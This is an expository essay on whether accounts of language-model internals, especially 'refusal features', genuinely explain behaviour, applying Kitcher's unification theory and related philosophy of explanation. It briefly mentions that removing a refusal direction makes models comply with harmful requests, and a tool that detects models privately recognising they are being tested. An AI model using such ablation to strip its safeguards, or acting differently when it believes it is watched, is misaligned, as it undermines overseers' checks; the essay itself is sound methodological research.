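# How to tell whether an account of a model's internals explains its behaviour or would fit any behaviour

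## Accounts of model internals and how they can fit any outcome

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying its inner workings. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but nobody writes the resulting program, which consists of millions or billions of numbers. Researchers have to examine the finished network's internals to find out how it produces its answers, and they usually conclude that some part of it is responsible for some behaviour. Such a claim is an *account* of the behaviour. Some accounts contain real information about the network, while others would have fitted whatever it did.

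A user asks a language model to write a phishing email, and the model declines. Someone who has looked at the model's internals says that it declined because its "refusal feature" was active. This may explain the refusal, but the speaker could also have accounted for the opposite outcome. If the model had written the email, the speaker could have said that the refusal feature was not active enough. If a measurement had shown the feature at full strength while the model wrote the email, the speaker could have said that a "helpfulness feature" outweighed it. The account fits every outcome until the speaker specifies which quantity in the network is the refusal feature, how strong it has to be for the model to decline, and what can override it.

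### The basic vocabulary

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its *activations*. A layer may compute thousands of them for each word or word fragment, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

A *feature* is a property of the activations, often a direction in activation space, that researchers take to stand for a concept. The further the activations reach along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers turned to directions because a single neuron, whose activation is just one number, often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a fairly strict definition, in which a feature has to predict the concept and also make a causal difference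 to it. Researchers ordinarily use the word more loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that they sometimes mean the thing inside the network and sometimes the property of the input that it represents, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. The term "refusal feature" is especially ambiguous. It could mean a direction that stands for "this request is harmful" or one that stands for "the answer will open with an apology", and those are different accounts.

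One way to find a candidate feature is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property off the activations. Another is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Both tools find patterns, but a pattern can be present without affecting the model's output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

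A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers say carries out a behaviour. To check whether a feature or circuit affects the output, researchers use an *intervention*, which means changing an internal activation and observing how the output changes. In a simple example from Sharkey and colleagues, researchers run a model on "the capital of Italy is" and save its activations. They then run it on "the capital of France is", replacing one activation with its saved value. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment gives no information about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

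An account also has to separate the behaviour being explained from the internals that explain it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) follow a long tradition in treating an explanation as the answer to a "why" question, so the behaviour belongs in the question and the internal part in the answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should specify the behaviour precisely enough to settle what an explanation of it has to capture. "Why did the model refuse?" is not precise enough, because it could mean why the model declined this request and not a harmless one in similar words, or why it declines harmful requests in general. A fact about the model's internals could answer one of these questions without answering the other. The worst case is a refusal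 feature known only to be active when the model refuses, because citing it as the explanation just restates that the model refused.

### Four faults

People who distrust an account of a model's internals often call it unfalsifiable when they mean something else. They might have any of at least four complaints, which need different remedies.

An account may simply be false. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. Removing it makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied many kinds of non-compliance, including responses to requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, and found that different kinds have different directions. When they removed the direction for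 safety refusals, most safety refusals stopped, but a good share of the other kinds remained. The claim that this one direction controls every refusal is therefore false. A direction computed from a mixture of all the kinds did suppress refusal broadly, so a revised claim about a shared component may still be true. The original claim was at least definite enough for a measurement to contradict it, and researchers learned something about refusal as a result.

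An account may be *untested*. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. Less obviously, an experiment may test a weaker claim than the account makes. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss an Anthropic tool that turns an activation into a few phrases of English. Its developers used it to look for cases where a model believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. They compared test transcripts with real ones, made prompts more realistic and steered the model's activations, and the tool's readings changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld argue that these results show only that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. A state that tracked artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. The claim about a belief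 may well be right, but these experiments cannot distinguish it from the alternatives.

An account is *unfalsifiable* when no possible observation of the network would count against it. The refusal story above is an example. More experiments can't help, because every result would agree with the account, so its author has to restate it. Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim must rule something out. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) applied this requirement to interpretability early, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, and warned that a hypothesis nobody can quantify may be impossible to refute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that looks for causal mechanisms.

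An experiment by Anthropic researchers, which Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark, illustrates how a test could count against an account of a model's internals. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their account was that the model first identifies Texas and then Austin. When they suppressed the feature for Texas and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had still answered "Austin", that would have counted against their account. The features came from a substitute network that imitates the original, which is a weakness, but the answer came from the original model.

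An account can also be testable, and even pass its tests, but still be unilluminating. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to break down a small model's refusal direction. Exactly one of the features that make up the direction, number 2191, writes the opening token that carries the causal effect. It promotes "As" and its Chinese equivalents, presumably as in "As an AI". This is a definite finding, and it may be the one that matters to an engineer who wants to trigger or block refusals. But it does little to explain why the model treats one request as forbidden and another as fine, because it traces the refusal only to the opening word of the refusal itself.

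### How an account comes to fit anything

Unfalsifiability is the easiest of these faults to mistake for success, because an unfalsifiable account agrees with all the data. An account can become unfalsifiable because of its logical form, its loose link to the network, or how its defenders respond to a failed prediction.

Some accounts of a model's internals can fit any behaviour because of their logical form. "The model did X because its X feature was active" works for refusal, flattery, switching into Spanish or any other behaviour, and it could have been written just as easily if the model had done the opposite. Since nothing restricts what can replace X, completing the sentence is no achievement. The philosopher Philip Kitcher excluded patterns of this kind from his theory of explanation.

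An account can make a strict prediction without specifying which part of the network it refers to. For example, a researcher might predict that the refusal feature will be active before every refusal, but not say which of tens of thousands of features it is. With so many candidates, one is likely to match whatever the records contain. Sparse autoencoder features are also not a unique decomposition of the network's activity, as Hu and colleagues note, so a researcher who finds no suitable feature in one learned set can train another. There can be good reason to do so. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on the general text used for pretraining usually lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted data have them. But a researcher could also blame the training data for every negative result and never accept one.

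Researchers also have freedom in how they name a feature. Sharkey and colleagues report a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which Bolukbasi and colleagues found that human annotators gave very different meanings to the same direction depending on which body of text the examples came from. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state that is active in the same way for Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It could stand for Texas, for the group of three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. A researcher who can choose among these meanings after seeing the results can usually find one that fits.

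Finally, even when the form is strict and the link is fixed, people can still rescue the account by explaining its failures away. Removing an attention head, one of the components that carry information from one word to another, sometimes changes the output less than expected because later components partly make up for the loss. Hu and colleagues report that the amount of this self-repair varies from input to input. So whenever removing a component has no effect, someone defending the account can reply that the network repaired itself. This is sometimes true, and something similar happens in brains. When a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain is suddenly silenced, its singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to that region the singing recovers. The reply is a real hypothesis if it leads to a further prediction, such as which later components will change and in what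 direction, but if researchers bring it up only when an experiment goes wrong, no experiment can count against the account.

Researchers can also make an account fit any outcome by narrowing its claim without saying so. An account of refusal becomes an account of refusing harmful requests, then of refusing them in English. Narrowing a claim openly is ordinary science, and the work on refusal directions has done this. To prevent unannounced narrowing, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends that researchers set numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way and nobody can silently narrow it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim about what has gone wrong inside a model needs a stable causal unit and predictable intervention effects, as well as clear criteria for success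 or failure. It concludes that many current mechanistic interpretations don't meet this standard.

### When the fault lies in the method

A method, like a single account, can fit any outcome. If it produces a plausible explanation for every system researchers apply it to, its output alone is not a reason to believe any of those explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it images of people in social situations. Using the standard analyses of the time, they found brain regions that predicted social emotions. According to the paper, probing, sparse autoencoders, feature attribution (which scores how much each part of an input mattered) and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

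Sharkey and colleagues describe a related problem with the common practice of naming a direction after the inputs that activate it most. This practice often produces a plausible name for an arbitrarily chosen direction too. The resulting account may look definite on its own, but applying the method to a null model, a comparison system that lacks the mechanism in question, reveals the problem.

### The order of the tests

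It makes sense to start with the tests that need only pen and paper, because there is no need to run experiments on an account that fails them. The first is Kitcher's question of whether the account's form limits what one can derive from it, which a researcher can answer by writing the claim out as an argument. The second is to state what the account rules out before looking at the results. The researcher can then run the method on null models, limit the ways of matching the account's terms to the network's activations, and compare the account with rivals that fit equally well. The last test is to use the account to predict behaviour that wasn't used to build it.

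## Kitcher's restriction on spurious explanations

Kitcher's question about the form of an account grew out of a long debate on scientific explanation. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that scientists explain an event by deriving a description of it from premises that include at least one law of nature. The proposal fits much of physics, but it also allows derivations that explain nothing. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, Kitcher repeats a well-known example. A magician hexes some table salt, and the salt dissolves when someone puts it in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, which sounds like a law, so we can derive that this salt would dissolve. The premises are true and the derivation is valid, but the hex played no part in making the salt dissolve.

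Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, developed the view that scientists explain by unifying, which means deriving many facts with the same few patterns of reasoning. Whether a derivation explains its conclusion depends on the whole system of derivations it belongs to. For example, a special pattern for deriving that hexed salt dissolves is unnecessary if an existing pattern already covers all salt.

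### How the theory measures unification

The theory starts with K, the set of all statements the scientific community accepts at a given time. There are many ways to derive some of these statements from others. The *explanatory store*, E(K), is the set of derivations that best unifies K, and a derivation counts as an explanation if it belongs to that set.

To compare sets of derivations, Kitcher sorts them by their *argument patterns*. An argument pattern has three parts: an argument with blanks in it, filling instructions that say what may go into the blanks, and a classification that says which lines are premises and which line follows from them. Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, sets out one of Kitcher's favourite examples, from evolutionary biology. With slightly simplified lettering it runs:

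1. G and H descend from a common ancestor, A.
2. Members of A had F.
3. F is heritable.
4. Nothing intervened to modify F on the way from A to G or from A to H.
5. Therefore, members of G and H have F.

The filling instructions are to replace F with the name of a trait, and G and H with the names of groups of organisms. In the classification, lines 1 to 4 are premises and line 5 is deduced from them. If we put in whales, bats and warm blood, we get an explanation of why whales and bats are both warm-blooded. Other names give explanations of other shared traits. Ducheyne, in *Newton's Notion and Practice of Unification*, quotes a pattern of the same kind that Kitcher found in Newtonian mechanics. It begins with the force on a body and the body's acceleration, and connects them through the equation force = mass × acceleration.

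A *generating set* for a collection of derivations is a set of patterns that covers every derivation in the collection. Kitcher requires the generating set to be complete, which means that the collection must include every derivation that fits one of the patterns and is acceptable given K. Someone who adopts a pattern therefore cannot leave out the acceptable derivations that are inconvenient for them.

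The *unifying power* of a generating set goes up with the number of different conclusions we can derive and with the stringency of the patterns, and it goes down with the number of patterns. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, notes that Kitcher deliberately left open how much weight each factor should have.

Stringency is the least familiar of the three criteria. A pattern is stringent if few arguments can fit it. The common-descent pattern is fairly stringent, because an argument that fits it must have four premises, name a trait and groups of organisms in the right places, and match the pattern's structure line by line. Without a criterion like this, a single pattern that can produce any conclusion would get the best possible score.

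### Why stringency is not enough

The simplest catch-all pattern is "*p*, therefore *p*", with the instruction to replace *p* with any accepted statement. It is a single pattern that yields every statement in K as a conclusion, so no alternative can do better on two of the three criteria. But because every accepted statement fits it, it has almost no stringency, which seems to give Kitcher a reason to reject it.

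Kitcher saw that the problem is more serious. In Gijsbers's reconstruction of the argument, we can turn any good set of patterns into an equally good set that contains only self-derivations.

Suppose we list every conclusion that biologists can reach with the common-descent pattern, such as "whales and bats have warm blood". We can then make a new pattern, "*p*, therefore *p*", in which *p* must be a sentence on the list. This pattern would explain why whales and bats have warm blood by repeating that they do. It yields the same conclusions as the original. It is also at least as stringent, because each sentence on the list came from at least one way of filling the original blanks, so the original allows at least as many fillings. If we do the same for every other pattern in the set, we have as many patterns as before, they yield the same conclusions and they are no easier to satisfy, but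 all of them explain each fact by repeating it.

This is a cheat, since somebody had to use the real biology to compile the list. But none of Kitcher's three criteria penalises it, because they measure how narrow the filling instructions are, not where the narrowness came from. If the theory doesn't distinguish between evolutionary biology and a list of its results, it isn't a theory of explanation, and Gijsbers thinks it fails unless someone can solve this problem.

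### The restriction and the reason for it

Kitcher's solution is to test a pattern by loosening its filling instructions. The new instructions allow any expression of the same syntactic category, so any sentence may go where a sentence went before, and any name where a name went. If the loosened pattern would let us derive any sentence, then the unification that the original pattern achieves is spurious.

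The self-derivations fail this test. Their instruction was to choose *p* from a list, and without it *p* can be any sentence, so we can derive any sentence. The common-descent pattern passes because its last line always has the form "members of G and H have F". With the loosest instructions we could derive nonsense, such as "members of the Senate and members of the oboe family have Tuesdays", but never "copper conducts electricity". It doesn't matter that the nonsense is false, because the requirement that premises be accepted statements was one of the filling instructions we removed.

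Kitcher's reason concerns the words left in a pattern when its blanks are empty. Some are logical, such as "if", "and" and "therefore". The rest, such as "ancestor" and "heritable", are non-logical and carry the subject matter. In a good pattern, the non-logical words limit what can go into the blanks, but in the suspect patterns "the nonlogical vocabulary that remains is idling", as Gijsbers quotes from the 1981 paper. Only the filling instructions stop such a pattern from being used to derive any conclusion, and they are incidental to it, so Kitcher concludes that the pattern doesn't genuinely reflect what we believe about the world.

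An example about divine will makes the idling easier to see. Schurz (2014), in *Unification and Explanation*, attributes it to Kitcher's discussion of spurious unification:

1. Whatever God wants, happens.
2. God wants *p*.
3. Therefore, *p*.

In this pattern, *p* can be any sentence. Unlike "*p*, therefore *p*", the pattern has some content, because it mentions God and His wishes, and it looks like a theory. But we could replace "God wants" with "fate decrees", or with "the network has an active feature for", and still derive the same sentences.

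Schurz says that Kitcher rejects the pattern for its lack of stringency, and objects that stringency is easy to add. We could change the premises to "whatever God wants, happens, provided He has white hair" and "God wants *p* and has white hair". The new pattern is harder to satisfy but no better as an explanation. This is a good objection to any defence that relies on stringency alone, but not to the restriction as Gijsbers quotes it, because the conclusion of the new argument is still a bare *p*. However many details we add to the premises, the loosened pattern will still yield any sentence.

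### Gijsbers's objections

Gijsbers shows that the restriction excludes only patterns whose last line is nothing but a blank for a sentence. Any sentence can fill that blank, so such a pattern could yield any conclusion. If the last line contains any fixed words, they will appear in every conclusion, so the pattern can't yield sentences without them and the restriction allows it. The restriction is therefore very easy to apply, since we only need to look at the last line. Gijsbers argues that relying on the last line also makes the restriction exclude some patterns it should allow and allow some it should exclude.

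Kitcher's restriction is too strong because it rules out some ordinary reasoning. One of the most basic forms of argument is "*p*; if *p* then *q*; therefore *q*". Any sentence can take the place of *q*, so by Kitcher's test an argument of this form can never explain anything. Gijsbers gives the counterexample of explaining why a rose is red by saying that John planted it and John plants only red roses. That seems to be a good explanation, even though the same form of argument could be used for any subject.

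A defender of Kitcher could say that the rose really belongs to a narrower pattern, such as "X planted Y; X plants only flowers of colour C; therefore Y has colour C". The last line of that pattern isn't a bare blank, so it passes. But Gijsbers also has a more general argument, which this reply doesn't meet. If we can explain *p* and we can explain *q*, then surely we can explain "*p* and *q*", along with everything else that follows logically from what we have explained. So Kitcher's theory has to make room for logical deduction somewhere, and Gijsbers considers three ways of doing it:

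- We could add every valid form of inference to the generating set as a separate pattern. There are infinitely many, so the set would have no unity left, and the restriction would throw some of them out anyway.
- We could add one general pattern that lets us derive whatever follows from statements we have already explained. Its conclusion is a bare blank, so the restriction bans it.
- We could let logical inferences in without counting them as patterns. Then the most unified system would be one that used only logical inferences, and "*p*, therefore *p*" is a logical inference.

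This seriously damages Kitcher's aim of giving necessary and sufficient conditions for explanation, but it does less damage to the restriction's use as a warning sign. Both arguments end in a bare blank, but only the rose argument has premises we can check independently. We can find out who planted the rose without looking at its colour, for instance by asking John, whereas in the divine-will argument we learn what God wanted only by looking at what happened. The restriction can't detect this difference, but it does pick out arguments whose premises need that check.

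The opposite objection is harder to live with. Gijsbers gives this pattern:

1. *x* is bigger than the moon.
2. Therefore, *x* is bigger than the moon.

The filling instructions tell us to choose *x* so that the sentence is among the conclusions of some respectable pattern. However much we loosen them, we can only derive sentences of the form "*x* is bigger than the moon". The pattern therefore passes Kitcher's restriction, even though it is still a self-derivation. The same trick works on any pattern with fixed words in its last line, so the restriction does not solve the problem it was meant to solve. For common descent, the replacement is "members of G and H have F; therefore, members of G and H have F", with the instruction to use only names that appear together in a conclusion of the original pattern.

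Adding a rule that no premise may repeat the conclusion would let the restriction exclude the moon pattern, but not the rivals that Roland constructs. He takes the common-descent pattern and puts "God willed that" in front of each premise, so that God willed that G and H descend from a common ancestor, God willed that members of that ancestor had F, and so on. He then adds the premise "whatever God wills obtains" and keeps the old conclusion. No premise repeats the conclusion, and the last line has the same fixed words as before, so the rewritten pattern satisfies both the original restriction and the added rule.

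Roland can rewrite every pattern in science this way. The rewritten set has the same number of patterns and the same conclusions, and it is equally stringent, because any way of filling in an original pattern also gives a way of filling in its rewritten version. It may even score higher, because in 1981 Kitcher gave extra credit to sets whose patterns resemble one another, and the rewritten patterns all resemble one another in mentioning God's will.

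Kitcher's way of identifying the idle parts of a theory doesn't justify cutting God out of these arguments to get the original science back. Kitcher thought the mistaken parts of discarded theories had played no role in their successes. But Roland points out that Kitcher decides which parts are idle by checking whether they appear in the theory's successful patterns, and God appears in all the patterns of the rewritten set. If we check the original set instead, we assume that it is the better of the two, which is what we are trying to establish. We can't use Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more than we need, to choose the patterns either, because in Kitcher's theory the most unifying patterns determine what we need to assume.

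*Metaphysical Explanation*, which extends Kitcher's theory from science to metaphysics, says that its account inherits irreflexivity, the principle that nothing explains itself, directly from his. But if Gijsbers's construction is correct, Kitcher's theory as he stated it doesn't imply that principle, with or without the restriction.

### Charging for the premises

Kitcher counts the conclusions we reach but not the assumptions we need to reach them, so his criteria miss what the self-derivations and the divine-will arguments have in common. In 1994, Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert proposed a theory that counts both.

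They divide the statements we accept into basic ones, which we don't derive from anything else, and derived ones. Before counting, they break every statement into its smallest parts, so that "*p* and *q*" counts as two statements. Otherwise we could "explain" any set of laws by joining them together with "and" and calling the result a single law, a difficulty that Hempel had already noticed. Each part then has a weight that reflects its complexity, and theoretical statements weigh more than reports of particular observations. A change to our beliefs increases or decreases unification as follows:

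| | We add it as a basic statement | We derive it from basic statements |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | no effect | gain |
| Hypothesis | cost | no effect |

New observations carry no penalty, since a scientist shouldn't lose credit for looking at the world. A new hypothesis does carry a penalty, which is outweighed only if we can derive enough observations from it. Schurz and Lambert don't fix the weights, but suppose that each derived observation adds 1 and each new law subtracts 5. A law that lets us derive twenty observations then brings a net gain of 15, while a law invented to account for a single observation brings a net loss of 4.

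Under these rules, deriving *p* from itself earns no credit, because *p* must be a basic statement before the derivation and remains one afterwards. The same is true of "*x* is bigger than the moon", so we don't need a special restriction on the last line.

The divine-will pattern scores worse than no explanation at all. Schurz points out that using it to explain a number of facts requires a separate speculation about God's wishes for each one, made up after the event. Each speculation weighs more than the fact it is supposed to explain, and the law that whatever God wants happens adds further weight. If each fact weighs 1, each speculation 2 and the law 5, then explaining twenty facts gains 20 and adds 45 in new assumptions. Including the claim about white hair makes the balance worse. Roland's rewritten biology should lose to ordinary biology for the same reason, since it adds claims about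 God's will to every argument and derives nothing new from them.

Gijsbers agrees that Schurz and Lambert's theory of unification is the more promising one. But because it has no exact weights, some changes are neither clearly better nor clearly worse. It also counts coincidences as unifying. Gijsbers imagines a vanished town known only from a list of its inhabitants' names, their clubs and whether they were bald. Every member of the local Rotary club was bald. If the club was large enough, we can derive so many entries on the list from the statement "all members of the Rotary are bald" that adding it increases unification overall. Yet belonging to the Rotary isn't why John, a member, was bald. We can use Schurz and Lambert's theory to judge whether a generalisation summarises a lot of data compactly, but not whether it is more than an accident.

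### Causes and effects

Unification also has trouble with the direction of explanation. In the standard example, we can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the sun's position and the laws of optics. We can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, given the same laws and position of the sun. Both derivations are valid, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the other way round. Hempel's theory couldn't account for this, and Kitcher accepted that his own had to.

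Gijsbers sets out Kitcher's 1989 answer. Scientists already have a very general pattern that derives an object's size from how it came into being and what has happened to it since. Adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows gives no new conclusions, so it reduces unifying power. Replacing the general pattern with the shadow pattern would not work either, because objects that are transparent, give off light or stand in the dark cast no shadows. We could derive the height of a tower in the dark from the shadow it would cast if somebody shone a light on it, but we would need a different pattern for transparent objects, perhaps based on the shadows they would cast under a coat of paint, and another for light sources. The general pattern unifies more because it does the job of all these shadow patterns.

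The answer works only if we know the history of every object. Suppose we have measured a flagpole's shadow but don't know who put the pole up or how. Then the shadow pattern lets us draw a conclusion we couldn't reach otherwise, and unifying power may well rise. To avoid this, Kitcher would have to assume that scientists have complete information, which is the kind of idealisation he had wanted to do without.

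Gijsbers describes a better rival than the shadow pattern, even with complete information. It derives an object's earlier states from its final state and the changes it went through. The fundamental laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so this backward pattern covers everything the forward one does. It is a single pattern and needs no imaginary lights or coats of paint. The two patterns therefore unify equally well, although the backward one explains causes by their effects. Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, had already argued that the theory is intrinsically unable to account for the direction of explanation. He concluded that unifying power alone can't settle whether an argument explains anything.

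Ducheyne makes a related point about Newton, whom Kitcher took as a model. To explain why the water in the harbour of Batsha, in present-day Vietnam, stays still on certain days, Newton supposed that two equal tides reach the harbour by different routes, six hours apart, and cancel out. Other harbours need other suppositions. Ducheyne finds no standard pattern behind these explanations. In each, Newton worked out which causes were acting and then allowed for whatever disturbed them locally.

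Schurz and Lambert build the direction of explanation into their rules. They include our best causal knowledge among the beliefs to be unified, and they give a bonus to arguments from cause to effect and a penalty to arguments from effect to cause. This gives the right answer about the flagpole, but it means they give up Kitcher's hope of deriving causation from unification. By 2014 Schurz no longer treated unification as a defining condition of explanation. He counts it as one typical virtue of a good explanation, alongside causal information and showing that the event was to be expected, and he thinks none of the three is necessary or sufficient.

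## Writing a feature claim out as an argument

Kitcher's restriction applies to arguments, so we have to turn a claim about a network into an argument before we can test it. Take the claim that a model refused a request because its refusal feature was active. With α for a kind of output and F-α for the matching feature, the pattern behind the claim is:

1. Feature F-α was active.
2. The activity of F-α produces outputs of kind α.
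3. Therefore, the output was of kind α.

The filling instructions are to replace α with a description of an output, such as "refusal" or "answer in Spanish", and F-α with the name of a feature. Lines 1 and 2 are premises, and line 3 follows from them.

The everyday version of the claim, "it refused because its refusal feature was active", leaves out line 2, which is the causal claim and the one that takes experiments to establish. Writing the claim out also shows that the instructions don't include a way to find F-α in the network. We have only its name, which comes from the output.

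### Applying the restriction

Kitcher's restriction, taken literally, allows this pattern. Gijsbers's shortcut lets us check only the last line, which contains fixed words as well as a blank. Every conclusion will therefore begin with "the output was of kind", however much we loosen the filling instructions.

This is a poor reason to accept the pattern. The fixed words in the last line only limit the subject to the model's output, which is all the account was meant to cover. So we might make the restriction relative to the subject, and call a pattern spurious if its loosened version would yield every possible description of the output. The feature pattern immediately fails this test.

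Unfortunately, so do accounts that nobody should reject. At each step, a language model gives a score to every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. If the model always emits the token with the highest score, we can argue:

1. Token *t* had the highest score.
2. The model emits the token with the highest score.
3. Therefore, the model emitted *t*.

With loosened instructions, *t* can be any token, so this pattern also yields every possible output. We can likewise derive any acceleration from Newtonian mechanics if we are free to choose the force and the mass. A theory that covers every value of a quantity has to be able to yield each one, so this breadth can't be what is wrong with the feature pattern.

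### A criterion that holds the case fixed

Suppose a model has just processed a prompt, and we have a record of its activations and scores. If "Sorry" has the highest score, we can derive only "Sorry" from the token argument, and we would have to change the record to derive "Sure". With the feature pattern, we could derive either a refusal or a helpful answer from the same record, because we can still decide which feature to call F-refusal, how active it has to be, and whether the account was meant to cover requests like this one.

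One way to test an account is to fix the feature, the threshold and the scope before anyone sees the output, then check whether we could have used the account to derive a different output from the same input and internal state. If we could, the account fits whatever the model does.

The criterion adapts Kitcher's restriction. It keeps the filling instructions that somebody wrote down in advance, whereas Kitcher's test loosens all of them. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) uses his argument patterns to discuss explainable AI, and several philosophers have debated whether networks can have unifying explanations at all, but that debate is about unifying power, not the restriction. The case for the criterion is therefore an argument about what derivations allow, not a finding about networks.

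A feature claim written out as an argument has to be specific. "The refusal feature" might become "feature 804 of this sparse autoencoder, trained on layer 12, read at the last token of the prompt". The position matters because a feature read halfway through the answer may only reflect a refusal already under way. The activation threshold has to be a number. The scope has to cover both prompts and outputs, which means deciding beforehand whether a reply that gives half the help and a warning counts as a refusal.

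Suppose the threshold is 2 and the reading on a request for a phishing email is 3.1. The account predicts a refusal, so it is wrong about this prompt if the model writes the email. Its author can still reply that a helpfulness feature outweighed the refusal feature, but only if the original statement named that feature and gave a rule, such as "the model refuses if the refusal reading is more than twice the helpfulness reading". With that rule included, the account still predicts exactly one output for each record.

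Many models choose the next token partly at random, so the same internal state can lead to different outputs. An account of such a model should yield a definite probability, such as a 90 percent chance of refusal. To apply the criterion, we then check whether we could have derived a different probability from the same record.

An account can meet the criterion and still be false. If we pick a feature at random and fix a threshold for it, the resulting account predicts one output for each record and will probably be wrong about half the time.

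### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate doctor tells his examiners that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, a power to cause sleep. Philosophers have since used the joke to criticize explanations that just rename what they are meant to explain. A refusal feature looks like another such explanation, because we ask why the model refuses and learn that something in it makes it refuse.

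The candidate's answer does have a little content, because it implies that the sleep came from the opium and not from the late hour or the patient's expectations. Similarly, "its refusal feature was active" implies that the refusal came from the model and not from a separate filter that the company runs in front of it. But neither answer helps us predict anything about the next patient or prompt.

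A disposition, such as opium's power to cause sleep, can explain something once we identify its basis independently of its effect. Chemists isolated morphine from opium in the early nineteenth century, and in the 1970s pharmacologists found the receptors in the nervous system that it binds to. We can now test a substance for morphine without seeing whether it puts anyone to sleep. We can also predict that opium will lose most of its effect if we remove the morphine or give the patient a drug that blocks those receptors.

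Someone defending a refusal feature can give the same reply. If researchers find a direction using one set of prompts, they can measure its activation on a new prompt before the model answers, so line 1 of the argument becomes a measurement. They can test line 2 by changing the activation and observing the output. If they know the feature only as "whatever is active when the model refuses", they can do neither, and Molière's joke applies. The reply doesn't explain why morphine's binding makes people drowsy or why this request activated that direction, and each of those explanations needs its own argument.

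### Features that can be wrong

Researchers often name a feature after a property of the input. A "harmful-request feature" is supposed to represent a request as harmful, and it should be possible for that representation to be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses this possibility of error to distinguish representation from information. Information is whatever we can learn from a thing's causal history, so it is always true, whereas a representation can be false, as when somebody lies.

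Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the model uses that information in its task, and they could, at least in principle, misrepresent it. Activations misrepresent a property when they generally carry information about it but, on a particular input, the later layers treat them as indicating something untrue. Harding distinguishes this from the absence of a representation, where the activations carry no information about the property on any input.

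In one of her invented examples, BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, we would change the activations so that the later layers treat "waltzes" as a noun, and leave everything else unchanged. If BERT's judgement improves, the misrepresentation helped cause the error.

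It is difficult to change one property without affecting others, because the same activations carry information about many properties. Harding imagines BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where it correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". In her example, researchers erase the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. They conclude that BERT was using that information, but they have unknowingly also damaged its information about the sentence's structure, which could also explain the result. Harding therefore requires probes for all other properties to give almost the same readings before and after the change. Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations, she also requires the change to show up in every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. Real experiments can only approximate these requirements.

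Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a reverse test, in which they would copy the relevant activations from an input that has the property into the run on an input that lacks it. They would then check whether the model becomes predictably more likely to treat the second input as if it had the property.

The condition is useful because it rules out features that we name after outputs. If "refusal feature" means whatever is active during refusals, it can never be active by mistake. A harmful-request feature could be active by mistake when a programmer asks how to kill a process on a computer. If the model refuses, we can say that the model misrepresented a harmless request as harmful. This account predicts that the model will help the programmer if we lower the feature's activation.

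A defender of the label could also dismiss every mismatch between the label and the request as misrepresentation, an error inside the model. Harding's information criterion limits this defence. If the feature is active on harmless requests as often as on harmful ones, it carries no information about harmfulness, and the label is wrong.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects Harding's misrepresentation criterion, which says that representation should explain a model's successes and misrepresentation its failures. Yetman's objection is that the outcome also depends on how the system uses the representation. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is right only about the highways will do fine by staying on them. Yetman instead requires that an internal state carry information the system can exploit,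 that exploiting it make robust behaviour possible, and that the state play a causal part in that behaviour. Under these conditions, a map doesn't represent the ink at the factory that printed it, even though it carries information about the ink, because nothing the traveller does depends on that information.

This is a good argument against inferring misrepresentation from failure. It doesn't show that a representation might be incapable of error, and the map with the wrong side streets clearly errs. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Someone assessing a feature claim need only ask what would count as the feature being wrong about an input. If the author can't say, the label probably adds nothing to the measurement.

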